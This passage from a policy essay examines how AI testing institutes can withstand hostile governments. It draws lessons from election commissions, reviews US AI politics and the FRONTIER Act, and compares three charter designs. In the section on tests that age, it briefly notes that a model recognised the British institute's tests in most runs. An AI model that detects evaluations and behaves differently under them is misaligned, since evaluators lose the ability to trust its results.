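| Both parties attack, but each usually complains only when it has been wronged | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Opponents recount the votes and get the same result | 95% | 20% | 83% |

The last column is the chance of the observation under a fair commission divided by the sum of the two chances. For the recount, this is 95 ÷ (95 + 20), or 83%. If parties attack whatever the commission does, the outsider learns nothing from the attacks and stays at 50%.

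The saying is therefore true only when parties are fairly honest critics, and they are least honest when an election is close and they have a defeat to explain. Attacks from both sides may also mean that a commission is incompetent. In India in 2025, the opposition alleged that the electoral rolls contained false voters, and a leading politician of the governing party made the same charge about seats that opposition leaders had won. Both could have been right about the rolls, but neither charge would show whether the errors helped anyone.

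Attacks from only one side do not prove that an electoral commission is biased. If only one party is willing to lie about the count, only that party's supporters will turn against a fair commission. A commission that tries to draw equal criticism from both sides may become unfair. If one party breaks the spending rules ten times and its rival twice, fining them the same number of times would favour the worse offender.

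People learn more from a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. When a judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejected a complaint from Bolsonaro's son, Brazilians learned more than they would have from the same decision by a Lula appointee. Congratulations to Lula from right-wing presidents were informative for the same reason, while praise from Lula's allies and Trump's accusation were predictable.

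The direction of errors can also be a sign of bias. If an unbiased commission makes 100 counting mistakes, about half should help each party. Chance alone would produce a split of 70 to 30, or a more uneven one, less than one time in 10,000. Such a split would call for an investigation, but it would not prove intent. In Bihar, for example, a document rule applied equally to everyone could still remove more of one party's voters if that party's voters were poorer. Outsiders can run this check only if the commission publishes each error, as India's Supreme Court made the country's election commission do with deleted names.

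### Which responses to attack work

Letting opponents check the result has the best record. In Kenya, it turned a dispute about the commissioners' honesty into one about numbers, which a court could settle in two weeks. Indonesia's published tallies helped in the same way in 2014. In Brazil, each voting machine prints a tally at the polling station, so parties can add up the results themselves. The military's role there in 2022 shows that an inspector who wants to find problems can turn every question into an accusation. A commission can limit this risk by giving all parties the same access, on terms fixed long before the vote, and by requiring inspectors to publish what they tested.

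There is also good evidence for fast court review, both from Kenya and from Birch and Van Ham's finding that independent courts help most where commissions are weak. But a 14-day limit leaves little time to examine computer records. The court must also be separate from the body that ran the election, and Brazil's is not.

The evidence on explaining procedures in advance is mixed. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (John Carey, Brian Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports survey experiments in the United States and Brazil. Reading about an election's safeguards made people more confident in it, and so did reading corrections from sources they would not have expected to defend the result. But people in a survey have to read the message, and in a large field study in Texas, which Donovan and Bowler describe, researchers sent conservatives messages about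 election laws and security and found no effect on their confidence in the count or their belief in fraud. Local election officials are more confident in elections than the public is, and the party gap among them is generally narrower, perhaps because they know how the work is done. Inviting sceptics to work at polling stations may therefore do more than advertising, though people who volunteer may already be more trusting.

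Counter-attack has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has compared commissions that hit back with similar ones that did not, and because those that fight hardest usually face the worst threats, a simple comparison would make fighting back look less effective than it is. Police and prosecutors have to deal with threats against election staff anyway, but arguing with politicians can make the commission look like a political rival. When India's commission demanded an oath from Gandhi, the argument shifted to his conduct, and his supporters learned nothing new about the disputed entries. Checking a random sample of the entries in front of both parties would have shown whether they were valid.

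## How far the lessons carry over to AI, and what a charter should contain

AI testers and their critics often cannot agree on what would count as a mistake, whereas an election commission and its critics can check a disputed voter roll together because both know what a false entry looks like. AI oversight differs from elections and monetary policy in other ways too, and these differences affect which protections are worth having.

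### No agreed measure of success

People can judge a central bank by inflation, and a budget office by comparing its forecasts with what happened. An AI safety institute is harder to judge, because if no AI disaster happens, nobody knows whether the institute prevented one. Researchers also have not settled how to measure the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework for AI and found that the framework's evaluations and audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the American AI safety institute in 2024, complains in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that each company invents its own tests, calls them red teaming and puts them on its website.

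Suppose an institute warns that each of ten models has a 2% chance of contributing to a serious attack in any given year. Even if the institute is right, there is an 82% chance that a year passes without an attack, and a 36% chance that five years pass without one. A government that wanted to close the institute could call it alarmist after every quiet year. Campaigners for AI safety have already had a similar problem. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes how they gave early warnings about AI and pathogens, then lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the risk was still limited.

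This makes it very hard for an institute to earn a reputation for predicting disasters. It can more easily earn one for being right about smaller claims that others can check within weeks, such as whether a determined user can get past a model's safeguards.

### Tests that age within months

The Congressional Budget Office can compare its forecasts over decades, but an AI test becomes useless once every new model passes it. It also becomes less reliable once models recognise it, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in most of the British institute's runs. A law that named particular tests would soon be out of date, but leaving the choice to the institute would let a hostile director replace a hard test with an easy one and present the change as an update. Running the old and new tests side by side for one round, and publishing both results, would make a weaker test harder to hide.

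Budget cuts also harm an AI institute sooner than they would an election commission. If an institute stops developing tests for a year, it may no longer be able to judge the newest models.

### Access and secrecy

Unlike an election commission, which holds the ballots it counts, an AI tester needs the developer's permission to examine a model. As far as Reich knew, no company had left the voluntary American arrangement by January 2025. He thought companies gained from it because they could say someone else had assessed their models and might be better protected if something went wrong. Those benefits give a company a reason to stay, but a much weaker one if it expects to fail. The case for legal protection is therefore stronger in AI, but the most valuable protection may be a right to examine models rather than a limit on dismissals.

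Secrecy is a harder problem, because an AI tester cannot publish working instructions for a cyberattack the way Kenya's commission could put its results forms online. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let developers remove trade secrets and security details from their public reports, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

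Giving rival parties a share of control is more useful when outsiders cannot check the evidence. A few legislators from each party, with security clearance, could read the full results and tell the public whether the published summary is fair. They could do this without agreeing on how much risk to accept.

### Markets and defenders

Investors sometimes punish attacks on a central bank within hours, but they may welcome an attack on an AI regulator. On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, technology shares fell sharply. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and to doubts that the industry's huge investments would pay off. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses over several days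 at $2.5 trillion. If fear of regulation caused even part of those losses, share prices might rise when a president weakened AI oversight. A serious accident could reverse that reaction, but the oversight body would already be weaker by then.

AI oversight has some organised supporters, but few of them have backed a testing body. In June 2026 the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the civil liberties group ACLU and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed a ban on state AI laws. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has asked the new Congress to set such standards.

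A testing institute also makes fewer enemies than a regulator or an election commission, because it imposes few burdens and never has to tell a party it has lost power. Leicht found that AI institutes had met much less resistance than AI rules, and that most of the institutes' political trouble came from controversial policies attached to them. Many of these differences matter less for statistics offices than for central banks, so an AI tester can probably learn more from statistics offices.

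### What American voters want

Americans' opinions on AI follow party lines much less closely than their opinions of the president do. The table combines an October survey, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, *Trump and AI* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters have also found broad support for regulation.

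| Share who | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Put safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Approve of Trump's work as president (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 32% | 77% |

Another 42% of Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy, so many of them could still follow the president's lead. Voters also don't yet consistently favor either party on AI. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on handling the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats.

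Navigator Research also asked people to pick the three regulators they would trust most. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33% and AI companies with 21%. These results are encouraging for independent oversight, but few voters are likely to choose a candidate over the issue. The share who put AI among their top five issues tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, but only to 21%, compared with 61% for the cost of living.

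### Divisions within both parties

Republican leaders disagree about whether AI poses a problem. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could police themselves. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced models. Hawley also wants a national pause in building data centres, and the left-wing Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has introduced a bill to impose such a pause (Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026)).

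Democrats mostly want regulation but disagree about its form. When Trahan and Obernolte released their first draft in June, House Democrats' own AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the draft's three-year ban on state laws had drawn criticism before its release. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator allied with the Democrats, wants the government to own half of each major AI company, and Trump has also discussed government stakes. A government with shares in a developer would have a new reason to pressure the people who test that developer's models.

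These cross-party alliances have produced many bills but no law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Campaign money and the new Congress

Two groups on opposite sides of the AI debate spent a combined $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, while its rival Public First supports regulation. They spent $21.3 million of the total for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and who lost his Democratic primary.

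The industry did worse in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI campaign groups lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million from AI and cryptocurrency groups, about $170 million of it from crypto, and finds that most of the money in competitive races supported losing candidates.

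These defeats may make legislators less afraid of the industry's money, but they are weak evidence that voters want a protected AI testing body. Chow (2026) describes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that much of the public anger was about data centres. Voters can resent higher electricity bills without having a view on who should test AI models.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Claims Journal reports that they plan bills to require independent tests of advanced models and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. Trump opposes mandatory rules and could veto these bills, so supporters may try to add the measures to legislation that Congress has to pass every year. Committees can question executives and demand documents without the president's consent, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare for such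 inquiries early in the new Congress. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator, campaigned for an independent agency that could police developers.

### Acting before the parties take sides

Neither party has a fixed line on AI, so legislators have a reason to protect an AI tester now, as insurance against the other party. They don't know who will win the presidency in 2028 or which party the tester's findings will embarrass. Once one party sees the tester as an ally, the other will resist protecting it.

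But politicians may not think the testing body valuable enough to protect. The House Science Committee's bill to put the American centre into law will expire in January unless both houses pass it first.

Legislators could also protect the wrong thing. In 2024, Leicht argued for building institutions first and leaving contentious rules until the dangers were easier to see. But an institute without rules behind it still depends on companies' goodwill. Reich hoped that a narrow focus on national security would make the American institute as useful to Trump as it had been to Biden. The institute survived but stopped releasing its reports, so a narrow focus may protect a body's existence better than its freedom to publish.

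The chance to act may not last long. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. If one party campaigns on beating China and the other on slowing down, a tester's warning will sound like support for one of them. The presidential campaign will begin in earnest during 2027, so the coming year may be the best time to act, though a serious accident could suddenly change the politics.

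### Three charters and five events

The following comparison is a thought experiment about how three charters would cope with the same events in a country with two main parties and an election every four years.

- The unit sits inside a ministry. A minister appoints its director, sets its budget every year and approves its reports. Developers give it access voluntarily.
- The board runs a body created by statute. Its seven members serve seven-year terms, one of which ends each year, and the government can remove them only for cause. A committee with equal numbers from both parties must approve new members. The body has a five-year budget, a legal right to examine models and a duty to publish on fixed dates.
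- The auditors are five accredited private firms under a public supervisor with 20 staff. By law, every large developer must undergo a yearly audit and pay into a common fund. The supervisor assigns firms by lot, and each firm publishes its own findings.

The hostile government in the table is led by a party that campaigned against AI oversight. Four years later, the former opposition returns to power while its rival's appointees are still in place. In the last event, the body or one of the firms wrongly reports that a new model can help make a pathogen. "Add" marks a clause missing from the charters above.

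| Event | Charter | What fails | What holds | Clause that makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile government wins | Unit | The minister replaces the director and stops reports | Private advice, if ministers want it | Add: publication without a minister's approval |
| | Board | Cooperation from ministries | Leadership and publication, unless the government changes the law | Removal only for cause |
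| | Auditors | Strict supervision | Yearly audits | Firms publish their own findings |
| Former opposition takes over | Unit | Expertise that left under the last government | Reports can restart at once | The minister's control of the unit |
| | Board | The new government's hope of changing course quickly | Continuity | Approval of members by both parties |
| | Auditors | Weak firms still have licences | The duty to undergo audits | Add: licences that expire every three years |
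| Budget halved | Unit | New tests and well-paid experts | A few cheap tests | Add: a budget lasting several years |
| | Board | Little until the five-year budget ends | Most testing until then | The five-year budget |
| | Auditors | Half the supervisor's checks on audits | The audits themselves | The common fund |
| Largest developer withdraws access | Unit | Tests of its unreleased models | Tests of models already on sale | Add: no government contracts for untested models |
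| | Board | Testing while a court decides | The right to return | Add: a penalty larger than the gain from refusing |
| | Auditors | The developer's own audit | Audits of other developers | Add: fees due even if a developer refuses its audit |
| Serious error | Unit | The minister may hide it or close the unit | A quick correction, if the minister wants one | Add: outside review with a publication date |
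| | Board | Some trust, perhaps the chair's job | The other members and the body's powers | Add: outside review with a publication date |
| | Auditors | The firm's reputation and perhaps its licence | The other firms' work | Add: a second firm repeats the test by its own method |

The unit does worst against a hostile government but recovers fastest afterwards, because the new minister can reverse the damage with an instruction. The board resists longer but recovers more slowly. The hostile government fills one seat a year and reaches the four seats needed for a majority only in its last year. Its successor's first three appointments replace members appointed before either government took office, and only the fourth replaces one of the hostile government's appointees. Those appointees would therefore hold the majority for most of the successor's term.

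Requiring both parties' approval makes this less dangerous, but it also lets either party leave a seat empty. The charter could let the old member stay for six months, then have a neutral panel fill the seat if the parties still disagree.

Cutting the audit supervisor's budget does damage that outsiders may not notice. Suppose the supervisor normally repeats part of 10 of the 50 audits done each year. If the cut reduces that to five, the chance that any one audit is checked falls from 20% to 10%. All 50 audits still take place, but audit firms have less reason to do them well.

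A penalty for refusing access has to be large. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $365 million, about 1.2% of revenue, for one violation lasting a whole year. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% would be $900 million. The developer might find either fine worth paying to hide a dangerous result, so barring the untested model from government contracts or from sale would be a stronger threat.

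A serious error by an oversight body poses a different danger from a partisan attack because the body's critics are right. Protection from dismissal may then keep an incompetent chair in office. The law could allow removal when outside reviewers find a serious failure, provided that the government does not choose the reviewers. Private firms can limit the damage by checking one another's work, but not if they all use the same faulty test.

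### Where American law gets in the way

The United States already has such a unit. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the American centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but a White House office still asked the centre's staff for informal reports.

Because of *Slaughter*, an American version of the board could probably have either members protected from removal or the power to compel developers, but not both. The approval committee would probably be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission that members of Congress may not appoint officials who enforce the law. The Senate can confirm or reject the president's choices, but the majority party can do so without the other party's votes.

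Congress could put the tester under its own control and let both parties choose its leaders, but another body would then have to enforce the tester's access. If the Commerce Department had that job, a hostile president could tell it to do nothing. The FRONTIER Act contains a possible solution, because state attorneys general who opt in could also seek the Act's fines. A president cannot dismiss them, and some would probably belong to the other party.

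The bill is otherwise close to the audit charter. The Commerce Department would license and oversee private verifiers, and the commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model in an emergency. The president could dismiss whoever supervises the verifiers, so the duty to examine large developers would need to be in the statute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office that would carry it out. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, which would remove other overseers.

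American law allows an agency to be funded outside the yearly budget. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. A year later, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. A charter clause providing such funding protects a body from yearly bargaining, but a determined majority can still cut the money.

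### Clauses to put in a charter

No charter in the comparison survives all five events undamaged. A country could combine them by giving dangerous tests to the board, using private auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety rules, and leaving decisions about acceptable risk to a minister. Whatever the form, six clauses seem worth having:

- The tester chooses its tests, and runs old and new versions together before dropping one.
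- It publishes on fixed dates without a minister's approval. Legislators from both parties may read whatever it withholds.
- It can examine models that companies use only internally, and someone whom the government cannot dismiss can enforce that right.
- Both parties have a say in appointments where the constitution permits it, with a fallback when they disagree.
- Outside reviewers investigate serious errors and publish their report by a set date.
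- Employees of the tester, the auditors and the developers can report suppressed findings directly to the legislature.

If legislators can pass only one of these, the power to publish without a minister's approval is probably the best choice. It costs little, places no new duties on developers and has a good chance of surviving a challenge in an American court. A tester that can publish can at least tell the public when a company refuses access or a minister cuts its budget.
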